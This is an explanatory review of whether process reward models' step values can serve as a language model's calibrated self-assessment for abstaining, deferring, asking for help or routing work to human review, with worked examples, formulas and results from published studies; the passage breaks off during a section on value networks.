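# Can learned step values tell a language model when to abstain, ask for help or call for human review?

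## What is a step value, and what would make it a usable self-assessment?

A large language model usually works through a hard problem in writing before it gives an answer. Researchers divide that text into steps. A step is one unit of written reasoning, or one action when the model is operating software. They call the model that writes the steps the policy, and the problem plus every step so far the prefix. A scorer, usually a separate model, can read the prefix after each step and return a step value, which is a number that rates how well the work is going.

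Step values were first used to choose among candidate solutions. They might also serve as a language model's assessment of itself. A low step value could trigger the model to stop or ask for help, as people do when they notice they have lost track of a calculation.

In this example, a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 14 pens and divides the rest equally between 2 classrooms. How many pens does each classroom get? The solution below is faulty, and the values beside it are invented.

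| The prefix ends with | Step value |
|---|---|
| the problem, before any step | 0.90 |
| 5 × 12 = 60 pens bought | 0.94 |
| 60 − 14 = 56 pens left | 0.11 |
| 56 ÷ 2 = 28 pens for each classroom | 0.04 |

The subtraction is wrong (46 pens are left, so the answer is 23), and the value drops at that line. The division after it is correct arithmetic, but the value stays low because it is assigned to the whole prefix, which still contains the mistake.

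The 0.11 could mean either of two things. It could be a correct-so-far probability, the chance that all the steps up to this point are right. A perfect scorer of that kind would give 0 from the subtraction onwards. Or it could be a success probability, which Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define for a question $q$ and steps $x_1,\dots,x_t$ as

$$p = \Pr(\text{the policy eventually yields a correct answer} \mid q, x_{1:t}).$$

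On that reading, 0.11 might be exactly right if this policy goes back and repairs its subtraction about one time in nine. A model trained on step labels to output such numbers is usually called a process reward model (PRM), and the term covers both readings. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes the ambiguity in a footnote and uses step correctness, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the success probability of the prefix. A scorer learns one or the other depending on how its makers label the steps.

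The idea is older than language models. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the total reward a program can expect from each situation onward. A program learning tic-tac-toe can keep a table of its estimated chance of winning from each board position. After a move, it can shift the earlier position's estimate a fraction of the way towards the later one's. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied this idea to school arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer only, and trained a "verifier" to predict that mark after every token (a word or piece of a word). In one of their examples, the score drops sharply after a line that gives the sum of 64 + 16 + 8 as $64 instead of $88. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with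 process- and outcome-based feedback*, added scorers trained on human judgements of individual steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scaled this up to 800,000 human step labels. By picking the best-scored of many sampled solutions, their system solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test, whose problems are much harder than school arithmetic.

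According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process reward models have since become "a central component of test-time scaling", the practice of spending more computation on a question to get a better answer. They now score the actions of software agents as well as lines of mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that no one can simply mark an agent's individual action right or wrong, so its correctness has to be estimated from the task's final outcome.

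Most of this work uses a scorer to choose between candidates, so only the order of the scores matters. Squaring every value would still select the same solution. More generally, Park and colleagues point out that any transformation that preserves order leaves the ranking unchanged but changes the calibration. The size of the score matters when deciding whether to release an answer at all, since there may be no other answer to rank it against.

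### Calibration and discrimination

A scorer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 of them right. For step values, each prediction is about a prefix, and it is right if the work so far is sound or if the attempt eventually succeeds, depending on what the value is meant to predict.

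Two measures dominate the literature. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right case and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for rain forecasts at the United States Weather Bureau. (His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.) He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is $p$ but states $s$ expects a penalty of $p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2$. This is smallest when $s = p$, so exaggerating and hedging both increase the expected penalty.

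The expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. It sorts the cases into $B$ bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of cases that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases $n_b$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well the scores separate right cases from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute size. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right case has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, and the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a tie as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning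 Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because a confidence signal can order answers well even when its numbers are on the wrong scale, and calibration measures would rate such a signal poorly.

Selective accuracy, the accuracy on the cases a system answered, is closer to actual use. It means little without the share of cases the system declined, because a system can score well by answering almost nothing. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reports both. Its method lets a user set a tolerable error rate, then declines as many cases as needed to meet it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method could guarantee 2% error with 99.9% probability by declining about 40% of the test images. A prediction counted as right if the true label was among the top five guesses.

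### Ten answers and two reporters

Either calibration or discrimination can be perfect while the other is poor. Suppose a policy gives ten answers, six of them right, and two reporters each assign every answer a probability of being correct. Reporter A gives 0.6 every time. Reporter B gives 0.99 to each of the six right answers and 0.95 to each of the four wrong ones.

| | Reporter A | Reporter B |
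|---|---|---|
| Mean stated probability (true share right: 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.974 |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.374 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.361 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy after withholding the four lowest-scored answers | 60% on average | 100% |

A has no calibration error, but it can't help decide which answers to withhold because it gives them all the same score. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a weather forecaster who does the same by stating the long-run frequency of rain every day, and calls this forecaster well calibrated but "clearly useless". B is severely overconfident, but it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) describes the same case as B, a forecaster who has perfect foresight but attaches the wrong probabilities to the two outcomes.

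B's fault is easier to fix than A's. Anyone who has seen some of B's answers graded can relabel 0.99 as 1 and 0.95 as 0, which makes B's scores perfect. Relabelling can't fix A, which gives right and wrong answers the same score.

This is a good reason to distrust any evaluation that reports ECE alone. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), which scores both final answers and individual steps, reports ECE but never uses it to settle a comparison, because a constant guess at the base rate can bring it to 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor prefer measures such as the Brier score, which reward a probability for being informative as well as calibrated. But the Brier score also places A ahead of B. Murphy's decomposition, which Yates reviews, shows why. The score is the spread of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting the cases, which gives 0.24 +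 0 − 0 for A and 0.24 + 0.361 − 0.24 for B. B earns the largest credit available, but its penalty is larger than that credit.

Whether A's or B's fault does more harm depends on how the user acts on the numbers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and a withheld one scores 0. Releasing an answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p - 4(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only above $p = 0.8$. A user who takes A's numbers at face value withholds all ten answers and scores 0. A user who takes B's at face value releases all ten and scores 6 − 16 = −10. B's numbers therefore do more damage at first, even though they separate right answers from wrong ones and A's don't. Once the user learns how B's numbers relate to correctness and moves the cut-off to 0.97, the user releases only the six right answers and scores 6.

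### Four tests

A step value has to pass four tests before it can serve as a policy's assessment of itself:

1. The number means what it says. Of the prefixes scored 0.8, about 80% turn out well.
2. It separates good work from bad.
3. It concerns this model's own chances, as opposed to the quality of the text in general or the chances of some other model.
4. Acting on it improves the outcome after costs.

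Reporter A's scores are well calibrated but don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Reporter B's scores separate them but are poorly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies psychologists' measures of confidence to language models. It uses a participant much like B to show that calibration is independent of separation, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, and it argues that a usable score needs both. A user will misread a poorly calibrated score, and a score with no metacognitive sensitivity can't help the user tell which answers are more likely to be right.

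A usable step value must estimate this particular model's chance of success. A strong policy might finish the pens problem correctly from its first line 99 times in 100, and a weak one only 60 times. A scorer that receives only the text must give both the same number, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Park and colleagues offer this as a likely reason why ready-made process reward models misjudge success, since the chance of success depends on the policy and how it generates its answers, and the scorer receives neither as input. Fitting the scorer to one policy's results can correct this, which may well be enough for deciding when to stop. It would not show privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's own correctness that another model reading the same text could not recover.

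Whether acting on a step value helps depends on the circumstances in which it is used as well as on the value itself. If a policy is right 97% of the time and its mistakes do little harm, releasing every answer may beat any filter, however good the scores. A fair test compares the filter with simple alternatives, such as always answering or withholding the same share of answers at random.

### What a low value can set off

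The downsides differ because a low value can lead to at least four different responses. Discussions of "knowing when you don't know" often don't distinguish between them.

Abstention means withholding the answer. The question stays open, and any correct answers withheld are lost. Uesato and colleagues implement it in the simplest way, by setting a score threshold that leaves a chosen share of questions unanswered.

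Deferral means letting a stronger model or a person answer instead. In a medical example from Guo and colleagues, human doctors take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. A low step value isn't enough to justify deferring, because the decision also depends on the alternative's chance of success and its price. If the policy has a 30% chance of success and the stronger model has a 35% chance at ten times the price, deferring may be a waste.

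When a policy asks for help, it keeps the task, requests something specific, such as a missing fact or a hint, and then continues. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how much the help would raise the chance of success, which a step value doesn't measure. A value could be 0.2 because the user left out information the problem needs, such as the number of boxes, or because the algebra is too hard for the policy.

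In human review, the policy still does the work, but a person inspects it and then approves, corrects or rejects it. Servajean and Servajean see the appeal of having people check only the outputs that the system reports as unreliable. A team that can read 50 cases in 1,000 needs only a correct ranking of the cases, so Reporter B would serve it perfectly. But under a fixed rule that sends every answer scored below 0.9 to a person, nobody would review B's four wrong answers, which are each scored 0.95.

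## What do step labels teach a model to predict?

Papers on process reward models often use the term "step correctness" for two kinds of label, which teach a model to predict different probabilities. Human annotators mark where a solution goes wrong, so their labels teach the model to predict the probability that the solution is correct so far. Automatic labelling has a policy finish the solution several times and counts how often it gets the right answer, so these labels teach the model to predict the probability that this policy will succeed from that step.

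### Marking the first mistake

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a school arithmetic problem, its reference solution and a solution written by their model. The annotator looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake are labelled correct (1), and the mistake and every step after it are labelled incorrect (0). For the pens problem, the labels would be 1, 0, 0.

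The annotation produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later dropped the work of four who disagreed with the others too often. The rest agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. Solutions that reached the right answer were harder to judge. Annotators gave those the same verdict 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.34.

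The method is even harder to apply to more difficult mathematics. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, in which experts with doctoral-level training located the earliest error. They could see a reference solution. Even so, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions given to the experts, mainly because no three of up to five experts agreed. The team asked only for the earliest error because it is debatable whether the steps after it are correct. If a step finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number.

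### Counting successful continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels steps without human annotators. A policy generates $N$ continuations from a prefix ending in the step, and a program checks only their final answers against the known one. If $K$ of them are correct, the step's label is $K/N$.

The label is a noisy estimate. If the true chance of success is $p$, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

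which is 0.125 for $p = 0.5$ and $N = 16$. A prefix with an even chance of success would get a label of 0.375 or lower, or 0.625 or higher, about 45% of the time. Halving the noise takes four times as many continuations, and 16 for each of Uesato's 9,856 steps would already come to 157,696. (*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains on the count itself to allow for this noise.)

Many developers discard the fraction. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes the "soft" label $K/N$ from a "hard" label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. The chance of a hard label of 1 is $1-(1-p)^N$. With eight continuations, that is 0.57 when the policy succeeds 10% of the time and 0.94 when it succeeds 30% of the time. A scorer that learned these labels perfectly would return 0.94 for a prefix from which the policy fails 70%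 of the time. Recalibration could correct this in principle, but every prefix with a success probability above 0.5 would score between 0.996 and 1, so these prefixes would be very hard to tell apart.

### Learning from the final outcome alone

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier with a method that takes less compute because it needs no extra continuations. It labels every prefix with the final result of its solution, 1 or 0. Uesato and colleagues trained one of their scorers the same way. The method looks crude because a good first step gets a 0 whenever the policy makes a mistake later.

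It works in the ideal case because the zeros and ones average out. Suppose many solutions pass through the same prefix and a share $p$ of them succeed. Cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, charges a scorer that outputs $s$ a penalty of $-\log s$ for each success and $-\log(1-s)$ for each failure. The average penalty and its slope are

$$L(s) = -p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s), \qquad L'(s)=\frac{s-p}{s(1-s)}.$$

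The slope is zero only at $s = p$, so the scorer does best by returning the true success probability. Soft labels have the same optimum, because $K/N$ equals $p$ on average.

The ideal case assumes unlimited solutions from the policy and a scorer flexible enough to fit them. In practice, most prefixes longer than a step or two occur only once. The scorer has to generalise from similar prefixes, so what it learns depends on which features of the text correlate with success.

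### Where the two targets part

A valid first step on a hard problem has a correct-so-far probability of 1, whichever policy wrote it, but a weak policy might succeed from there 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time. After a wrong step, the chance of success can exceed the correct-so-far probability, because the policy may correct the error or reach the right answer by a flawed argument.

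The two quantities are still related. Let $c$ be the correct-so-far probability, $a$ the chance that the policy succeeds if the work so far is sound, and $b$ the chance that it succeeds if the work contains a mistake. Then

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = c\,a + (1-c)\,b.$$

This equals $c$ for every prefix only if $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, meaning the policy never fails from a sound position and never recovers from a bad one. A mistake usually lowers the chance of success, so the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) seems to go too far in suggesting that correctness and value "could be orthogonal".

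In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues measured how often solutions with correct final answers contain at least one wrong step. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 18.8% on MATH. It was 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which both contain olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models available in 2024, so the shares may differ for current models.

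The better target depends on the use. A tutor showing the working to a student, or a reviewer deciding which line to check, needs the correct-so-far probability. A system deciding whether its answer is likely to be wrong needs the success probability, because the correct-so-far probability would be very high at the start of every hard problem, when the system has only restated the question correctly.

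First-mistake labels have no way to record a repair, since every step after the mistake gets a 0. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address this by estimating two probabilities at each step. The "break" probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound work, and the "repair" probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. The chance $g_t$ that the work contains no unresolved error is then

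$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

Suppose $g$ has fallen to 0.10 after the bad subtraction in the pens problem, and the policy then corrects 56 to 46. With a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of a new error, $g$ rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.82. It still scores the work so far, but it can recover once a mistake is corrected. When Gan and colleagues fixed the repair probability at zero, accuracy fell by 3.3 points in beam search, which keeps the best-scored partial solutions at each step, and the score on ProcessBench fell by 1.3 points.

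### What trained scorers pick up in practice

Uesato and colleagues trained a scorer on outcome labels and tested it on 913 held-out steps. Its predictions matched the outcome labels 77% of the time and the human step labels, which it was never trained on, 85% of the time.

Part of this gap could come from early steps, because a sound first step has an outcome label of 0 if the solution later fails, and no scorer could predict that failure. But the researchers found a similar result on the last step alone, where the two labels differ only if the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. Their explanation is that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They also warned that the result might be specific to this kind of problem, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

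Later evidence supports that warning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained scorers on Monte Carlo labels, on labels from a language model asked to judge each step, and on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. The table shows how well each scorer found errors on ProcessBench. Each ProcessBench figure is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which the scorer located the first error and the percentage of sound solutions in which it found no error. The last column gives the accuracy, averaged over seven tests, of choosing the highest-scored of eight solutions.

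| Labels | Solutions in training | GSM8K errors | Omni-MATH errors | Average of four sets | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The Monte Carlo labels produced the best error finder on school arithmetic, as Uesato and colleagues' results on similar problems would suggest, but the worst on Omni-MATH, where solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps. The scorer trained on these labels also passed only 54% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86% for the scorer trained on human labels. This would be expected when a success probability is used to detect errors, since sound work on a very hard problem can still be unlikely to reach the right answer.

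Little of this is visible in the last column, where a scorer only has to choose an answer. The order of the three methods is reversed, the differences are about a point, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any of them, at 66.2%. *DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast between two scorers built on the same base model. On ProcessBench, the one trained on human labels scored 57.5 and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 25.3, but both reached 47.2% accuracy when choosing among 64 solutions from a fine-tuned Mistral model.

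In a newer, apparent exception, Gan and colleagues trained one version of their scorer only on outcomes and another only on human step labels, and the two scored similarly on ProcessBench, at 56.2 and 58.3. But a language-model judge had removed cases from the outcome data where the final answer and the reasoning disagreed, so the remaining outcome labels carried some information about the steps. The version trained on human labels also used only a fifth of Lightman's data. Training on both sources gave 65.8.

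Researchers usually call the mismatch between Monte Carlo labels and step correctness "noise". *SCAN* (2025), for example, attributes it to the limits of the model that writes the continuations, which can reach a wrong answer after a correct step. The resulting label is wrong if the aim is to find errors, but it is the information needed to predict failure, provided that the model writing the continuations is the policy that will be used.

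Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of the data. A scorer of the same size trained on this filtered data reached 73.5 on ProcessBench. But the filter discards the cases in which sound work leads to failure or flawed work to success. A scorer trained on what remains should be better at finding errors, though there is less reason to trust its score as a forecast of whether the policy will succeed.

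### From step scores to one confidence

A decision to release or withhold an answer requires a single number for the whole solution. Researchers commonly use the last step value, the lowest step value or the product of all the step values.

Multiplying the step scores treats each one as the chance that a single step is right. Ten steps at 0.98 then give $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, if errors are independent. They usually aren't, because a policy that misreads the problem can get several steps wrong for the same reason. With a 2% chance of error at each step, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 0.80, if no two steps are ever wrong in the same solution, to 0.98, if all ten are always wrong together. The product also falls with length. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, so a fixed cut-off would tend to withhold long solutions even when each step is as reliable as in a short one.

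Multiplying the step scores gives the exact probability that every step is right if each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are. The steps don't have to be independent. But if each score is the probability that all steps so far are right, the last score alone is enough, and multiplying the scores would count the risk of earlier errors more than once.

Multiplying success probabilities makes even less sense. If the policy has a 0.9 chance of success after every one of ten steps, the product is 0.35, but the chance is still 0.9. The minimum is also misleading, because it penalises a solution whose chance of success fell and then recovered. The last value accounts for everything written so far. Zhang and colleagues found that the last value selected answers best for scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum did better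 for those trained on human or judge labels.

Wu and colleagues also combine the two targets, by multiplying their scorer's output for correctness by its output for "potential", the chance of eventual success. The product scored 65.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 59.0 for the correctness output alone. They justify the product by the chain rule of probability, but that would require the potential to be conditional on the work being correct. If $c = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$, the true chance of success is 0.4, and multiplying it by $c$ again gives 0.2. The product may be a good score for ranking solutions or finding errors, but it isn't a probability of success.

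### Promise and progress in agent tasks

"Incorrect" is a poor label for an agent's click on the wrong link on a website, because the agent can go back and may have learned something useful. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that general process reward models handle such cases badly in data analysis. The models penalised an agent for guessing a column name that didn't exist, although the resulting error message showed it how to proceed. They also accepted a step in which the agent reported drawing a risk zone on a map and saved the file without errors, although the zone was missing from the image. Qiu and colleagues still label steps by correctness, but they use three labels to separate correctable, exploratory failures from irrecoverable mistakes.

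Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, drop correctness and score each action by its promise and its progress. Promise is the expected future success after the action, which is the success probability under another name. Progress is the change in promise from one action to the next. (Setlur and colleagues had already used a progress term in mathematics, as *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) recounts.) If $v_t$ is the scorer's output and $q_t$ its training target, the loss for one action is

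$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v_t-q_t)^2 + \beta\,\bigl[(v_t-v_{t-1})-(q_t-q_{t-1})\bigr]^2,$$

with $\beta = 1$ in the experiments. The second term penalises the scorer for getting the size of a change wrong. Both terms are zero when $v_t = q_t$ throughout, so the output is still an estimate of promise.

The targets come from temporal-difference learning, which shifts an earlier estimate towards a later one. Each target combines the scorer's later estimates with the final result, so labelling requires no extra continuations. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Monte Carlo labelling used 1.9 times as many tokens as temporal-difference labelling and led to a lower success rate in the widest beam search, 70.5% against 76.0%. A baseline that assigned each attempt's final reward to all its steps reached 54.5%. The advantage was 12 points on a crafting game but less than one point on a grid-world task, and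 each test had only about 100 tasks.

Xi and colleagues justify the progress term with the example of an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. They argue that promise alone undervalues this detour. An accurate success probability wouldn't undervalue it, because logging in is necessary and so doesn't reduce the chance of success. The example is better evidence that learned estimates mix closeness to the goal with the chance of reaching it than that a progress term is needed.

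Progress can't replace promise when an agent assesses its own chance of success. An action that raises that chance from 0.10 to 0.20 is good progress, but the agent will still probably fail. If an action lowers the chance from 0.95 to 0.85, progress is negative even though the agent will probably succeed. A rule that stopped the agent whenever progress was negative would halt the second task and let the first continue.

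## Are step values calibrated, and can they say how far to trust them?

Researchers can check a predicted success probability by having the policy continue from the prefix several times and comparing the prediction with the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Park and colleagues did this for six open policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two of them trained on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with another 60 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Each policy wrote eight solutions per problem and eight continuations from every prefix.

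Park and colleagues tested three ready-made process reward models. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on solutions where Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed on the first error. It finds errors well, but its scores greatly overestimated the chance of success. The table gives its calibration error before and after a repair Park and colleagues propose. The "equal-weight" error averages the gaps over the bins regardless of size, so a bin of ten prefixes counts as much as a bin of ten thousand.

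| Policy | MATH500, ECE | AIME, ECE | AIME, equal-weight error | AIME problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.492 → 0.131 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 0.458 → 0.399 | 2.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.401 → 0.087 | 0.394 → 0.289 | 9.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 0.389 → 0.283 | 8.9% |
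| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.476 → 0.076 | 0.361 → 0.157 | 7.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 0.368 → 0.126 | 14.1% |

Nearly all of the original error on AIME came from scores that were too high. For R1-Qwen-7B, scores above the measured success rate accounted for 97% of the squared error. On MATH500 the weakest policy had the largest error, as expected from a scorer that receives only the text and no information about which policy wrote it. On AIME the order was roughly reversed, and R1-Qwen-7B had both the highest success rate and the largest error. Perhaps a weak policy's mistakes on very hard problems are easy to recognise, while a better policy writes plausible steps that still don't lead to a correct answer.

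The success rate over eight continuations is only a rough estimate of the true chance of success, $p$. Even a scorer that always gave $p$ would have a mean squared error of $p(1-p)/8$ against the measured rate, or up to 0.031. That is small compared with R1-Qwen-7B's initial error of 0.414 on AIME, but it could be more than a third of the 0.082 that remained for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 after the repair.

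### Why rescaling the scores falls short

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which adjusts every score with a single number $T$. A process reward model typically produces two raw outputs, one for "good" and one for "bad", and the adjusted score is

$$\hat r = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{good}}-\ell_{\text{bad}}}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With $T = 3$, 0.95 becomes 0.73. But no positive $T$ can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so temperature scaling can't correct a score of 0.95 for a prefix from which the policy succeeds 5% of the time.

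Park and colleagues also tried two more flexible methods. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that maps old scores to new ones without changing their order, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. Either method can turn 0.95 into 0.05, but it does so for every prefix that scored 0.95, whether the policy nearly always solves the problem or nearly always fails it. The simple methods often helped with weak policies, whose scores were too high almost everywhere, but they typically failed when fitted on MATH problems and applied to AIME.

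Their own fix retrains a small part of the scorer, so the correction can depend on the kind of problem and the position of the step. It also replaces the single output with three, which estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. The training data come from 500 MATH problems, with eight solutions per problem, about 20 steps per solution and eight continuations per step, or about 640,000 continuations for each policy.

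The training method is quantile regression. If $\tilde p$ is the measured success rate and $r$ the output for percentile $\beta$, the loss is

$$\ell_\beta(r,\tilde p)=\beta\,\max(0,\tilde p-r)+(1-\beta)\,\max(0,r-\tilde p),$$

averaged over the three percentiles. For $\beta = 0.1$, an output that is 0.2 too high costs 0.18, and one that is 0.2 too low costs only 0.02. The slope of the average loss is

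$$(1-\beta)\Pr(\tilde p<r)-\beta\Pr(\tilde p>r),$$

which is zero when $\Pr(\tilde p<r)=\beta$. The output therefore settles at a level that nine in ten similar prefixes exceed. This is a cautious estimate, and the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles indicates how uncertain the scorer is about the prefix.

### How much the repair achieves

On AIME, ECE falls sharply, from 0.508 to 0.069 for R1-Qwen-7B, but a low ECE is easy to reach there because these policies rarely solve AIME problems. A predictor that gave every prefix a success probability of 0 would have an ECE equal to the average success rate. That rate should be close to the last column of the table, because a policy's chance of success averaged over its own prefixes is about the same as its chance of success from the start.

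By this standard, the repaired scorer does no better than always predicting failure (a value of 0) for half of the policies. For Llama-3.1-8B, always predicting 0 would give an ECE of about 0.027, against 0.078 for the repaired scorer, and a squared error of no more than about 0.027, against 0.041. For Qwen-2.5-7B the ECEs are about 0.089 and 0.098 respectively, and for Llama-3.2-1B they are practically equal. The repaired scorer is clearly better only for R1-Qwen-7B, the policy that solves the most problems.

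The equal-weight error is harder to lower by predicting failure for most prefixes, as long as others still receive high scores. It stayed at 0.399 for Llama-3.1-8B and above 0.28 for both Qwen-2.5 policies. Some of this error may be noise from bins with few prefixes. But a system that releases answers above a high cut-off would act on those high scores, so their accuracy matters even though they are rare.

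On MATH500, where success is common, the gains are smaller and more credible. ECE fell for all six policies, though by only 0.012 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The equal-weight error rose for two of them, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B. These increases are somewhat uncertain because Park and colleagues report an equal-weight error identical to the ECE for every unrepaired MATH500 score, which is unlikely unless the bins held equal numbers of prefixes.

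Using the median as the point estimate may also contribute to the low AIME scores. Suppose six in ten similar-looking prefixes always fail and the other four always succeed. The median success probability is 0, but the mean is 0.4, which is the chance that the next such prefix succeeds. A system deciding whether to release an answer needs the mean.

### What overconfidence costs

Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a chance $C$ of at least one success is

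$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}\right\rceil.$$

With $C = 0.99$, this comes to 1 attempt if $p = 0.99$, 7 if $p = 0.5$ and 44 if $p = 0.1$. The researchers computed the number before the policy wrote any steps and capped it at 64.

With the original scores, the rule allotted an average of 1.04 attempts to each MATH500 problem because the scorer had rated almost every problem at 0.99 or higher. The scorer did not take the policy into account, so the allotment was the same for all six policies. Llama-3.2-1B then got 22.8% of the problems right, about the same as with a single attempt, while choosing the highest-scored of 64 solutions reached 47.6%. With the repaired 10th percentile, the rule allotted Llama-3.2-1B 41 attempts on average, and accuracy rose to 46.2%. Qwen-2.5-7B received 15 attempts and reached 83.7%, compared with 79.9% for one attempt and 85.4% for 64.

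The unrepaired scorer could therefore be good for choosing among solutions but almost useless for judging how hard a problem was. Park and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B, another of the three scorers, was fairly well calibrated even without repair but poor at choosing among solutions. Picking its highest-scored solution out of 64 by R1-Qwen-7B gave 62.8% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt.

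Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance of success under this rule. At their settings, the bound is at most $0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 0.89$. The proof assumes unlimited sampling, a perfect way of picking the right answer, and test problems that statistically resemble the calibration problems. A scorer calibrated on MATH and used on AIME doesn't meet the last condition, so the bound isn't guaranteed on AIME, where overconfidence was worst.

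### Value networks trained alongside the policy

Some reinforcement learning methods already produce a success probability while training the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic or value network, to predict the final reward from each prefix. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's target is the current policy's success probability. The critic learns from the results of the policy it assesses, which in principle removes the main weakness of a ready-made scorer.

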